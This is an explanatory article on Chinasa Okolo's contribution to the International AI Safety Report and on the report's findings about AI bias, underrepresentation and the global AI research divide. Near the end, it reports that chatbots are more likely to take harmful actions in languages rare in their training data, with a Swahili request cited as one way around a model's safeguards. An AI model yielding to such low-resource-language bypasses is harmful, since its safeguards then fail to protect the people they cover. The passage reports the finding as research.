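# Chinasa T. Okolo's contribution to the International AI Safety Report

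## The report and the record of Okolo's part in it

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers the capabilities and risks of such AI and the technical methods for reducing those risks. A group of governments commissioned it in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal and the Mila research institute, chairs it. An interim report came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

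Chinasa T. Okolo, a Nigerian-American computer scientist, helped write the interim and full reports. Neither report has bylines on its sections. Okolo is on the list of writers, she has described her part in the interim report in a sentence or two, and a journalist has mentioned it in passing. These sources do not fully establish which pages she wrote.

### Where the report came from

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present, along with the European Union and the United Nations, agreed to support a common scientific account of advanced AI and its dangers. In a post on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio says the report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. He adds that the report, as requested, makes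 no policy recommendations. It reviews evidence and marks where experts disagree, leaving policy to governments.

A writing group of independent experts drafts the text, and an Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees comments on it. For the interim report, the panel had members from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. According to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), they helped shape the scope at the start and later gave feedback on the full draft. Panel members who still disagreed at the end could have their objections printed. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland did so, objecting that the tone was too negative and that the report didn't discuss human rights assessments. Senior advisers (26 in 2024) are established researchers who give advice and review drafts. A secretariat at the UK's AI Safety Institute runs the process with help from Mila, and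 Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the result. The British government agreed that the scientists should have complete independence, so the panel could object to the text but couldn't dictate what it said.

The interim report took six months. Bengio kept company representatives out of that round to avoid conflicts of interest, then opened the next one to them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) thanks Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies as reviewers, along with many civil society groups.

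Other writers, the scientific lead, the advisers and a panel of more than thirty people could all request changes to a paragraph before it was published. Even a perfect record of who wrote the first draft would therefore not establish who wrote the final wording.

### Who Okolo is

Okolo grew up in Kansas City, Missouri, the daughter of Nigerian immigrants, and earned a doctorate in computer science at Cornell University. She studied explainable AI, which aims to make an AI system's outputs understandable to the people who use it. In the biography on her website, she describes using ethnographic methods to learn how frontline health workers in rural India perceive and value AI, and asking how explanations could help people with little experience of technology. Her background is unusual for a report that people often associate with bioweapons and loss of control, but it suits the parts about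 who is missing from the data and the industry.

She was a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, when both reports came out. She has since founded Technecultura, which works on AI governance and safety for the "Global Majority", her usual term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East and Oceania. A 2026 speaker biography, the Global Inclusive Growth Summit's *Dr. Chinasa T. Okolo*, lists her as a policy specialist in the United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. She has also worked on the AI strategies of Nigeria and the African Union.

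### What the credits establish

The lists of contributors are the firmest evidence, and they answer only a narrow question.

| Edition | Date | Contributing experts | People in writing roles | Okolo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 16 | In the writing group |
| Full report | January 2025 | 96 | 29 | In the writing group |
| 2026 edition | February 2026 | Over 100 | 33 | Not among the named writers |

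The interim report had 16 writers, including the lead writer, Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center. Privitera was also lead writer of the full report, with a writing group of 28 made up of the 15 other interim writers, including Okolo, and 13 new members. The credits list each writer's affiliation but give a role only for Privitera and for Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos, who is listed in the full report as "generalist writer". They therefore show that Okolo was in the writing group for both reports, but not which topics she covered or how much she wrote.

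The second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) does not name Okolo among its writers, advisers or individual reviewers. She lists the interim and full reports among her publications, but not that edition. Not much should be read into this, because she was one of 15 people in the 28-member 2025 writing group who no longer had a writing role a year later.

The scope also narrowed. The second edition concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, while the 2025 report, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The new table of contents has no section on bias or the AI divide, the concentration of AI research and its benefits in a few countries. If those were Okolo's subjects, there was little left for her to write, which could explain her absence but doesn't establish the cause.

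### What Okolo says she contributed

The best evidence of which topics Okolo worked on is her own account. In September 2024, four months after the interim report appeared, she described it on the Brookings website in *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (Okolo, 2024). She wrote that she had contributed an analysis of the underrepresentation of non-Western languages and cultures in AI systems, which adds to the growing AI divide, and had analysed "various aspects of bias in AI".

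There is no good reason to doubt this first-hand account. Okolo gave it soon after the event, under her own name and her employer's, and the report's other writers could easily have contradicted her. Her account also fits her research.

Okolo's claim about her own work is narrower than it first looks, though. Her description matches the title of section 4.2.2 of the interim report, "Risks from bias and underrepresentation", almost word for word. She does not quite claim section 4.3.2, which covers the AI divide. She says she analysed underrepresentation, which makes the divide worse. Her article later discusses the divide at some length under its own heading, but that discussion is part of her summary of the report, not her description of her own work.

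The phrase "various aspects of bias" could also cover work on section 5.4 of the interim report, which returns to bias in discussing technical approaches to fairness. Contributing an analysis might mean writing finished paragraphs, or notes that Privitera or somebody else turned into paragraphs.

A second description suggests that Okolo wrote finished text for the report. In *Chinasa T. Okolo*, a profile for *TIME* magazine's list of the most influential people in AI, Chow (2024) wrote that she had recently "contributed passages" to the report, but he did not identify any of them. The profile appeared five days before her Brookings article, so Chow did not take the phrase from there. However, he had spoken to Okolo, and she may well have been his source for this too, in which case both accounts come from her. Chow also used the same phrase to cover her work on the African Union's and Nigeria's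 AI strategies, so he probably did not choose the word "passages" to describe her part in the report precisely.

Later biographies from Okolo's website and the Global Inclusive Growth Summit both describe her as an "expert contributing writer" to the report. The identical wording suggests a common source, and it essentially restates the credits.

### Does the text give her away?

Another approach is to compare the wording of her Brookings article and the interim report, which have plenty in common. Both discussions of bias open with the same thirteen words, "Harmful bias and underrepresentation in AI systems have been challenges since well before". A sentence on the lack of any reliable way to remove discrimination differs by one word. Both use a low-income woman of colour as the example of someone who faces several kinds of bias at once. On the divide, both list the same four barriers in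 the same order, from low digital skills to economic dependence on organisations in richer countries.

Okolo may have been reusing her own prose, but she may also have borrowed the phrasing from the report. The report came out in May, and she wrote the September article to tell Brookings readers what was in it. People who summarise a document borrow its phrasing whether or not they wrote it.

The rest of Okolo's article also summarises parts of the report that she never claimed to have written. On the pace of AI progress, she writes that experts variously support slow, rapid or extremely rapid advances, and that researchers still debate whether there has been progress on "fundamental challenges such as causal reasoning". Both points appear in the interim report's executive summary in nearly the same words. Nobody has suggested that she wrote the summary's paragraphs on scaling, so close wording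 is not proof of authorship. The overlap on bias and the divide is to be expected whether or not she wrote those sections.

The citations in Section 4.3.2 don't show that Okolo drafted it either. The section cites two of her works from 2023. A Brookings article on AI in the Global South is a source for the list of barriers, and a book chapter on global inequity in AI development supports a passage on the working conditions of people who label data. Researchers do cite themselves, but the section also cites a paper on unequal access to computing power by Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI, who was in the writing group with her, so the same reasoning would suggest that he drafted it. Another writer who needed a source on AI in poorer countries would have cited Okolo anyway, because she was a colleague with two recent publications on the subject.

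The citations show that her earlier research is part of the evidence for section 4.3.2, whoever drafted it, but her own statement fits section 4.2.2 best. The most likely reading is that she wrote at least some of 4.2.2 and contributed to 4.3.2, though the second part of that guess is much less certain.

A text of hers from before May 2024 that shared whole sentences with the report would be better evidence, as would a statement from Bengio or Privitera about who drafted what.

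### How far each claim can go

Okolo was certainly a member of the writing group for both the interim and full reports. She says she worked on underrepresentation and bias for the interim report, and her account is credible.

Her part in the full report is harder to establish, because she described her contribution in September 2024, four months before that report existed. The two sections that correspond to her subjects are 2.2.2, now titled "Bias", and 2.3.2, now titled "Global AI R&D divide". She probably had some involvement in them, since she stayed in the group, the subjects stayed in the report, and the second version built on the first.

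Okolo's authorship of sections 2.2.2 and 2.3.2 is an inference, and anyone who repeats it should label it as one. The writing group had nearly doubled since the interim report, with 13 new writers. Bengio writes in his foreword that the contributors had worked to improve the scientific rigour of every section and had restructured the report. In the interim report, he had singled out the AI divide as a topic he wanted the next report to treat in more detail, so the section on it was due for heavy revision, and one of the new writers could have done it.

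Better records of who drafted what would still not establish Okolo's own views. According to the disclaimer at the front of both reports, the text does not represent the views of the chair, of "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups" or of the supporting governments. The 2026 edition has the slightly softer "does not necessarily represent". Even a paragraph that Okolo drafted would be a synthesis of other people's research, agreed among dozens of contributors. The work she has published under her own name is a better source for her opinions.

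## Bias and underrepresentation: the findings and their evidence

In both reports, bias means systematic error in an AI system that favours some groups or worldviews and often produces unfair outcomes. Underrepresentation is the scarcity or absence of a group, language or culture in the data developers use to train or test a system. The central claim in section 4.2.2 of Bengio's interim report and section 2.2.2 of the full report is that general-purpose AI learns mostly from English-language and Western material, and that people whom this material leaves out get worse results.

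There is strong evidence that the data are unrepresentative and the outputs are biased. The evidence is weaker on how much of the bias comes from the data, and weakest on how often the bias harms people.

### How missing data can become harm

Language models learn largely from digitised books and web text, so their training data leaves out oral traditions and cultures with little presence online. Africans speak more than 2,000 languages, but Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found only 53 African languages among the 341 with an active Wikipedia in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*. Those 53 account for less than 5% of all articles, while German alone accounts for 4.6%. In FineWeb-2, a large collection of non-English web pages for training models, Russian makes up 13.3% of the documents and all African languages combined make up less than 0.5%.

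People then label the data. An annotator who doesn't know the culture can misread a meme, a joke or a sarcastic remark, and the model learns the misreading. Labels can also be poor measures of what developers care about, such as when test scores are used to measure academic potential.

The tests that should catch these problems often have the same gaps. The full report criticises Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a widely used test of what models know, for being US-centric and containing trivial and wrong questions. It cites one paper for both complaints and gives no figures. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) reports that adaptations of BBQ, a question-answering test for bias, mostly cover well-resourced languages of rich countries, such as Japanese, German and Korean.

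Finally, a system may be used in a setting its developers didn't have in mind. The full report gives the example of a model meant to support expectant mothers in rural Malawi, which "will not work as expected" if it was trained on data from mothers in urban Canada. The report doesn't explain how the model would fail, but it might give advice that assumes a hospital is nearby, or miss a danger sign because a woman describes it in Chichewa.

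The Malawi case is a thought experiment, and the writers cite no trial of such a model. The closest real system here is a maternal health chatbot in India, described by Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) in *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*. They built it with a health technology company, a non-profit and a hospital. It answers high-risk questions with templates written by experts. In a test on 150 labelled queries, the sorting step caught 86.7% of the emergencies. This system was designed for the women who would use it, and how much worse an imported one would do is still unknown.

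### What each kind of study can show

Both reports draw on audits of deployed systems, counts of what datasets contain, and controlled tests of model outputs.

Audits are the best evidence of harm, because researchers examine products that companies, hospitals or courts already use. The full report cites Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* on facial recognition, Obermeyer and colleagues on a health-care algorithm that underestimated the needs of patients from marginalised racial groups, and ProPublica's *Machine Bias* on software that predicts reoffending. But each of these systems was built for one job. The audits make it plausible that skewed data would also produce skewed decisions in a general-purpose model, but can't establish how often that happens.

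The interim report acknowledges that it mixes evidence on general-purpose AI with evidence on other AI systems, "because of the rich history of research in this space". One sentence covers facial recognition, recidivism scores and chatbots that repeat discredited race-based medicine. The full report mostly separates the two kinds of evidence, but not always. The interim report attributes bias against older job seekers to "some AI systems" and trouble with older people's finances to lending algorithms. The full report presents both as early findings of age bias in general-purpose AI. Its source on lending, Stypinska's *AI Ageism*, sets out a roadmap for research on age discrimination and does not test a language model.

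Dataset counts show directly what is missing, but not how its absence affects a model. They also depend on software that sorts web pages by language, which works poorly for African languages. *AfroScope* (2026) found that general-purpose language models can't replace purpose-built tools for this task. *Filipino Benchmarks for Measuring Sexist and Homophobic Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) does connect data to outputs. It found that how much bias a model learned in a language depended on how much text in that language it had seen.

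In a controlled test, the experimenter keeps the request the same and changes one detail, such as the name on a CV or the dialect of the message. Most of the evidence on general-purpose AI is of this type or close to it. The full report cites studies in which models responded differently to African American Vernacular English than to Standard American English, and others in which image generators mostly drew adults aged 18 to 40 when the prompt gave no age. Such tests can isolate what triggers a biased output, but they can't show whether an employer acted on it.

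### What changed between the two reports

The interim report had one sentence on political bias, which said that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the higher-rated ones, can make models more politically biased. The full report expands this to a paragraph, adding that different systems favour different ideologies and that a single system's leaning can change with the language of the prompt. In one study it cites, a model gave more conservative answers in languages associated with more conservative societies. There is some evidence that biased systems can change users' opinions, though the report calls for more research before judging the overall effect. The full report also adds findings on dialect and a passage on using explainable AI, the subject of Okolo's doctorate, to detect bias.

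The full report is more cautious than the interim report about compounding bias, where someone faces several kinds of discrimination at once. The interim report states that AI systems "exhibit a tendency towards intersectional biases", but the studies it cites there are about methods for detecting them. The full report says that systems "may" show compounding biases and that the evidence is "nascent and inconclusive".

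The evidence in the full report supports only a cautious claim that disadvantages of race and gender compound. In the studies it cites on CV screening and news writing, models often favoured White women's names over Black women's, which fits that claim. In some cases, though, Black or Hispanic men got the worst results, so the disadvantages don't simply add up. The full report also notes that researchers have barely studied compounding bias in non-Western categories such as tribe and caste.

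The full report is more positive about solutions than the interim report. The interim report calls bias "an unsolved challenge", while the full report credits technical fixes with "substantial improvements" but still describes them as unreliable.

### Newer evidence from low-resource languages

Low-resource languages are those with little digital text for training. Azime and colleagues compile scores on AfroBench-Lite, which covers seven tasks, from sorting texts by topic to mathematics, in 14 African languages.

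| Model | English average | African-language average | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |

These four models score about the same in English, but in African languages the best scores about 50% higher than the worst, so someone who chose between them on English results could easily pick a poor one for African languages. The gap between English and African languages also varies by task. GPT-4.1 scores 87.8 in English and 84.4 in African languages at identifying what a user wants, but 82.4 and 59.9 in mathematics. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the gap may be smaller now.

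Averages also hide differences among African languages. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) found that GPT-4o scored 12.0 to 19.9 points lower on average in 11 African languages than in English. But it scored 22.9 to 56.1 points higher in Afrikaans, the best of the 11, than in Bambara, the worst.

Bias is distinct from lower accuracy and harder to measure. Oppong, Nigatu and Okolo worked on that problem in a 2025 workshop paper, *Examining the Cultural Encoding of Gender Bias in LLMs*, which compared Twi, a Ghanaian language whose pronouns don't mark gender, with Amharic, an Ethiopian language whose verbs do. They wrote 1,038 English sentences using local names, pronouns, jobs and traits, then had Google Translate and GPT-4o translate them. Native speakers checked whether each translation kept the gender of the original.

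GPT-4o kept the original gender in 93.75% of the Twi translations and 79.33% of the Amharic ones. In Amharic, it turned 20.31% of feminine sentences masculine but only 2.51% of masculine sentences feminine. In Twi, it tended to translate "she" with the word for "woman" but "he" with the word for "person", as if male were the default.

The authors' conclusion that the models consistently favour men is a little too strong. GPT-4o's Amharic translations of English sentences with gender-neutral names were feminine 59.37% of the time, and sentences with words like "gossipy" and "jealous" tended to become feminine. That looks more like stereotyping than a plain preference for men. Amharic's lower score than Twi's also partly reflects grammar, because Amharic forces a translator to choose a gender where Twi often doesn't, which creates more chances for error.

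The paper's other tests are small. Oppong and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten prompts that each paired two jobs, such as a nurse and a doctor. Six of the images followed gender stereotypes, three showed two men, and one showed a woman as a videographer. The people had European features until the researchers asked for Ethiopians or Ghanaians. In the Amharic translations, names associated with certain religions and ethnic groups led the system to mistranslate verbs as violent ones. The researchers don't name the groups, to avoid spreading the stereotype, and don't report how often this happened. Still, the finding is an early sign of the ethnic bias that the full report described as little studied.

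A larger study suggests that how researchers ask matters as much as the language. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. The researchers put the same questions to eight models, and the answers matched the survey well, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five models not tailored to a particular country. They then asked the models for scripts and other media about a person in each role, without mentioning gender. Across those five models, the average male share rose from 44% to 66% overall and from 16% to 79% for cooks.

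The shift towards men varied widely by language. It was small and not statistically significant with English prompts about India, Kenya and Nigeria. It was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba than in English and about twice as large in Swahili, while Hausa showed no effect. The team recruited survey respondents through Facebook advertisements and so reached younger, more urban and better-educated people. This limits the survey, but the shift between a model's answers and its scripts doesn't depend on it.

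One model in the study, UlizaLlama3, moved towards women. Its developers had adapted it for Swahili with conversations mostly involving pregnant women and new mothers. A borderline result (p = .050) from a single model isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with the reports' claim that training data shape outputs.

More data won't help much if the data are bad. Nigatu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Machine Translation Datasets for Low-Web Data Languages* that the rush to collect large datasets for these languages puts quantity ahead of quality.

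### Can developers remove bias?

Section 5.4 of the interim report groups methods for reducing bias by when developers apply them. Before training, developers can add examples of groups that rarely appear in the data, or mask attributes such as race and gender. During training, they can use human feedback, or use a less biased model to train another. After training, they can alter the prompt, or add a classifier that detects a biased answer and makes the system generate a new one. Companies combine these methods because none is enough alone.

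Methods for reducing bias can also cause harm. Filtering out toxic text can change which groups appear in the data, and human feedback can introduce the biases of the people who give it. Both reports give the example of Google's Gemini, which produced images of women of colour as US senators in the 1800s, possibly because of an attempt to ensure diversity.

A deeper objection is that there is no agreed definition of success. The interim report's example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It was biased against African Americans by some measures but not by others.

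For example, suppose a court scores 100 defendants from group A, of whom 50 will reoffend, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 will. In both groups, the score flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. The groups are equal on those two measures, but the score wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who would not reoffend (40%) and 12 of the 70 in group B (17%). When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't have equal results for both groups on all three measures.

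The interim report leaves open whether fairness is achievable. Some researchers take mathematical results like this one to mean that no system can be completely fair. Others reply that a system can come close on several measures at once, often with little loss of accuracy. These positions are compatible, since the mathematics rules out exact equality and the second group claims only near equality. Much of this work also concerns predictions about people that can be checked later, such as who will reoffend, whereas a chatbot's story about a cook has no outcome to check.

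Kazemi and colleagues tried to correct the male skew with instructions. When they told GPT-5.1 to balance the genders, its output overshot towards women, and the correlation between its output and the local survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22. Telling models to match the country's real demographics avoided the overshoot but did not reliably improve the results.

Even an effective fix would require choosing a target for the model's outputs. Matching the survey would repeat patterns that the people surveyed may be trying to change, but aiming for balance would impose the developers' values on them. Kazemi and colleagues leave that choice to deployers, policymakers and the communities affected. The full report also recommends involving affected communities, but adds that participation may not resolve their disagreements.

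## The global AI divide: the findings and their evidence

Most languages that general-purpose AI handles badly come from countries that build little of it. Section 4.3.2 of Bengio's interim report describes how a few Western countries and China dominate AI research and development, and section 2.3.2 of the full report covers the same subject. Both attribute the gap to differences in money, skilled people, basic infrastructure and compute (the chips, data centres and other resources needed to train and run AI).

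There is plenty of evidence that the gap exists. The evidence on its causes is more indirect than either section suggests, and there is very little on what would close it.

### How the gap leads to dependence

The full report attributes the gap mainly to the rising cost of development. Developers typically train a leading model on thousands or tens of thousands of specialised chips, which most companies and universities in low- and middle-income countries can't afford. Running a popular system is also expensive. The interim report cites an estimate that OpenAI was spending $700,000 a day on this in April 2023, or about $256 million a year.

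Chips also need reliable electricity, and the people using them need a decent internet connection. The interim report lists power cuts and poor broadband among the obstacles. The full report adds that power grids and internet networks would cost billions of dollars in a country like Nigeria.

Shortages of talent and compute can worsen each other. Researchers who can't get compute at home have a reason to leave, and the full report warns that new infrastructure might go unused without experts to run it. According to both reports, the United States has the largest share of elite AI researchers and attracts the most talent from abroad. The full report's source for this is a little old, a 2021 paper on a survey of researchers' immigration preferences.

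Researchers who can't train a large model usually adapt an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of these models come from countries with strong digital infrastructure and are less accurate in many non-Western languages. The full report says that copyright and privacy restrictions further limit what researchers in low- and middle-income countries can do with foreign models and computing services. Many of these researchers therefore rely on partners abroad for compute and access to the leading conferences and journals.

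This causal chain is plausible, but much of the evidence on compute doesn't compare countries. The interim report defines the "compute divide" as the difference between large industrial labs and typical academic ones, and the full report says that unequal access is "most apparent" there. Academics in rich countries can be short of chips too. Inferring a gap between countries from that finding requires assuming that institutions in poorer countries are at least as short of money as American universities. They probably are, but neither section measures how much compute researchers in different countries can use.

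### Why the name matters

The interim report calls its section "Global AI divide", and the full report changes this to "Global AI R&D divide". The interim report's summary box had already used "AI R&D divide" alongside the broader name. The full report defines the term as a disparity in research and development between regions, but doesn't explain the change.

That definition leaves out who uses AI and who gains from it. The interim report discussed barriers to benefiting from AI as well as to building it. It also raised concerns that systems used worldwide mainly reflect the values and goals of large Western companies, and warned that harm to data workers could widen the disparity in "who reaps the benefits". The later section omits these points, although the full report covers inequality between countries in its section on jobs.

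A narrower term describes something easier to measure, because models and papers are easier to count than benefits. But a country could gain a lot from AI without building any large models, or build several while a few firms take most of the profit. Ghost work, the largely hidden human labour behind AI products, also fits poorly under the narrower term, because people who label data already take part in AI development and the problem is the terms on which they do so.

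### Counts and prices

The interim report says that American institutions produced 54% of large language and multimodal models in 2022. (Multimodal models handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images.) The full report says that 56% of notable models in 2023 came from the US. These figures don't show a trend, because the first covers particular types of model and the second covers models that someone has judged to be important.

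Even counts with the same label can mislead. Fudan University, summarising earlier figures, gives 61 top-tier US models and 15 Chinese ones in 2023, then 40 and 15 in 2024. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, counts 50 US models and 30 Chinese ones. The Next Web (2026) compared the 2024 and 2025 figures and reported growth in both countries, but Stanford HAI says that releases fell in all major regions in 2025. This is probably because Epoch AI, which compiles the data, keeps adding older models to its list, so the 2024 totals published earlier are no longer the right baseline.

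The interim report puts the price of an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip made for AI, at $15,000. The full report gives $20,000 to $30,000 as of November 2024. Neither cites a source for its price, so the difference is weak evidence that chips became more expensive in the six months between the two figures.

The prices do give a sense of scale. At the later price, 10,000 chips would cost:

10,000 × $20,000 = $200 million

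10,000 × $30,000 = $300 million

This leaves out the cost of the building, networking, electricity and staff. But a developer can rent chips for a few months, or buy them and use them for several models, so the purchase price isn't the cost of one training run. A chart in the full report puts the training cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. Either amount is far beyond a normal university budget, even in a rich country.

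### What the studies of data workers show

General-purpose AI depends on people to collect, clean and label data, and to rate models' answers. Both reports say that technology companies outsource much of this work to countries with lower wages. Workers may face graphic content, erratic hours, heavy workloads and little chance of advancement. The full report adds that the work can provide opportunities, but platforms move between countries in search of cheaper labour, which makes jobs less secure.

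The sources are mostly close studies of particular groups of workers. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators in India, along with industry experts and machine-learning practitioners. Miceli and colleagues worked with data workers at two outsourcing companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. The full report also cites Gray and Suri's book *Ghost Work* and Okolo's 2023 book chapter.

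Interviews are a good way to find out how a job works and what people dislike about it. An annotator can explain, for instance, that they have no way to challenge an unclear instruction, which a payroll dataset wouldn't show. But 25 interviews can't establish what share of data workers have this problem, or whether conditions are worse than in the other jobs open to them. That comparison matters if the work is both exploitative and better than the alternatives.

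The evidence on trauma is even narrower. The full report says that exposure to graphic content can lead to post-traumatic stress disorder, and cites one paper on commercial content moderators and another on people who annotate hate speech. Both groups do unusually distressing work, so the finding should apply to people who label violent or abusive material for AI companies, but not to people who draw boxes around cars in images. Neither report estimates how many workers do each kind of job.

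### Have attempts to close the divide failed?

The full report says that attempts to close the AI R&D divide "have not been successful". The attempts it names are wider access to compute, training in AI skills, and the open release of prominent models.

The claim that efforts to close the gap "have not been successful" is true if it means only that the gap is still there. That doesn't mean the efforts had no effect, because the gap might have been wider without them. To find out, researchers would need to compare places that received training or compute with similar places that didn't, and the section cites no study of this kind. The full report also says that these efforts need a lot of time and money, and that the impact of training programmes and infrastructure investment "remains unclear". Given that evidence, "have not been successful" is too strong, and "have not closed the gap so far"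 would have been accurate.

The claim about training is more careful. The full report states only that there is "no evidence" that the skills programmes run by large technology companies in Africa, Latin America and Asia improve the production of significant AI models. That may well be correct, but it is a strange test for such programmes, because a course in digital skills might help somebody get a job or run a business but should not be expected to lead to a model like GPT-4.

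Progress might also be hard to see. Researchers often measure AI research by counting papers in leading journals and conferences, all of which publish in English. Visa restrictions and high fees keep many researchers from LMICs out of these venues. The full report acknowledges this limitation, which weakens any confident claim of a failure to make progress.

As counter-evidence, the section cites Statista figures showing that India's concentration of AI talent rose by 263% between 2016 and 2023. That is about 3.6 times the starting level, which the full report doesn't give. The full report presents the rise as an example of improvement in both talent and "state-of-the-art model development", but the figure supports only the first, because it doesn't show whether those workers built any models. It also doesn't show whether training programmes caused the rise.

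China is a much better example of the second. The World Bank still classed it as an upper-middle-income country when both reports came out, so it was an LMIC by the usual definition. Yet both reports count it among the leaders. Few other LMICs have anything like its population, industry or state budget, so its experience is of limited use to Ghana or Nepal. But China's case shows that national income per person is a poor guide to which countries can build advanced AI.

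### How the account holds up in 2026

Model development is still highly concentrated. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which the US produced 50 (about 53%), China 30, South Korea 5, and Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong one each. A model with authors in two countries counts once for each country. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, using criteria such as technical advances and citations, so a useful model for Hausa or Quechua could easily be left out.

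Model production is even more concentrated in companies. Industry alone produced 87 of the 95 models, and academia alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 in total.

Compute is similarly concentrated. The US hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Governments have started building their own capacity, but very unevenly, according to a count of state-backed AI supercomputers in Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026).

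| Region | Public or public-private AI supercomputers, 2025 |
|---|---|
| China | 85 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 |
| North America | 41 |
| East Asia and Pacific, excluding China | 27 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 |
| South Asia | 2 |

These are numbers of machines, not computing power. Private companies own most of the world's large-scale AI capacity, and governments and universities can also rent it from them. The count excludes planned systems, including several in the regions at the bottom of the table. More than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, but Stanford HAI cautions that a published strategy shows intent rather than progress.

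The biggest change since the full report is in Chinese models' performance. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the best US model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The Next Web reports that US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. These figures exclude public money, which matters a good deal in China, but the comparison still suggests that spending is a poor predictor of how well the best models perform.

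Several of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. Bengio and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests, and that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. They also describe distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, as some researchers have done with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can't advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy, but it makes good models much cheaper to adapt.

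A developer in Nairobi can therefore start from a far better free model than when the full report came out. This narrows the gap in access much more than the gap in research and development. A downloaded model is also safer to build on than a service that a foreign company can switch off, because nobody can recall it. But the developer still depends on someone in Hangzhou or California to release the next model.

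Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year alone. This undercuts the full report's description of the US as a country that attracts AI talent, although the US still has more AI researchers than any other country. The decline doesn't show that people are staying in LMICs, since they may be moving to other rich countries. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person.

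The role of compute is the hardest part of the account to assess. According to the full report, the cost of training state-of-the-art models had grown two- to threefold a year and could exceed $1 billion by 2027. But Bengio and colleagues report that algorithms have become roughly two to six times more efficient each year, which reduces the compute needed to match an earlier model. Developers of the most compute-intensive models have nevertheless used about five times more compute each year, and the largest training runs have now probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations. These totals are often estimates because several leading companies don't disclose details of their training runs.

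An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, the 10,000 chips in the example above would need about 290 days to complete even 10²⁶ operations. More efficient algorithms may let more companies and a few more governments train a model as good as last year's best, but a typical university in an LMIC is still unlikely to be able to.

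Better algorithms don't necessarily help outsiders, either. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, which keeps much of the knowledge inside companies. Finding better algorithms also takes many experiments, and Bengio and colleagues say research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute. Compute therefore still looks like a major cause of the divide, but the full report focuses on the price of training a leading model, which reflects only part of compute's role.

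### What the 2026 edition kept

The 2026 edition has no section on bias or the divide because its scope is narrower. Bengio and colleagues chose this scope after extensive consultation. They argue that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report will complement other efforts, including the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

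This is a reasonable argument for dropping bias, which researchers had studied for years before general-purpose AI. It is weaker for the divide, because the full report had found hardly any evidence on solutions. The divide isn't among the examples in the new edition's footnote on dropped topics. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, nevertheless writes in a foreword that "fair access to compute and data" is essential for the Global South.

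Some of the material on bias remains, presented as a limit on what AI can do. The section on current capabilities cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture, but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. It also says that models recommend places in disadvantaged areas too rarely. A later section treats weak language coverage as a security problem, because some chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are rare in their training data. It gives making a request in Swahili as one example of a way around a model's safeguards.

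The 2026 edition's discussion of the divide focuses more on the use of AI than on who develops it, which partly reverses the full report's change of focus. Its section on jobs reports that more than half of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, against under 10% in many lower-income economies. These estimates come largely from Microsoft's data on Windows users, adjusted for mobile use and computer ownership, so they are probably least reliable where few people own a computer. The section also cites an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones, and warns that automation could reduce the incentive to send service work abroad.

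The section on open-weight models comes closest to the old subject of the global AI divide. It says that without such models, people in low-resource regions risk being excluded from AI's benefits, and it calls open weights "critical for enabling global majority participation in AI development". The full report had presented reliance on other countries' open-weight models mainly as a form of dependence.

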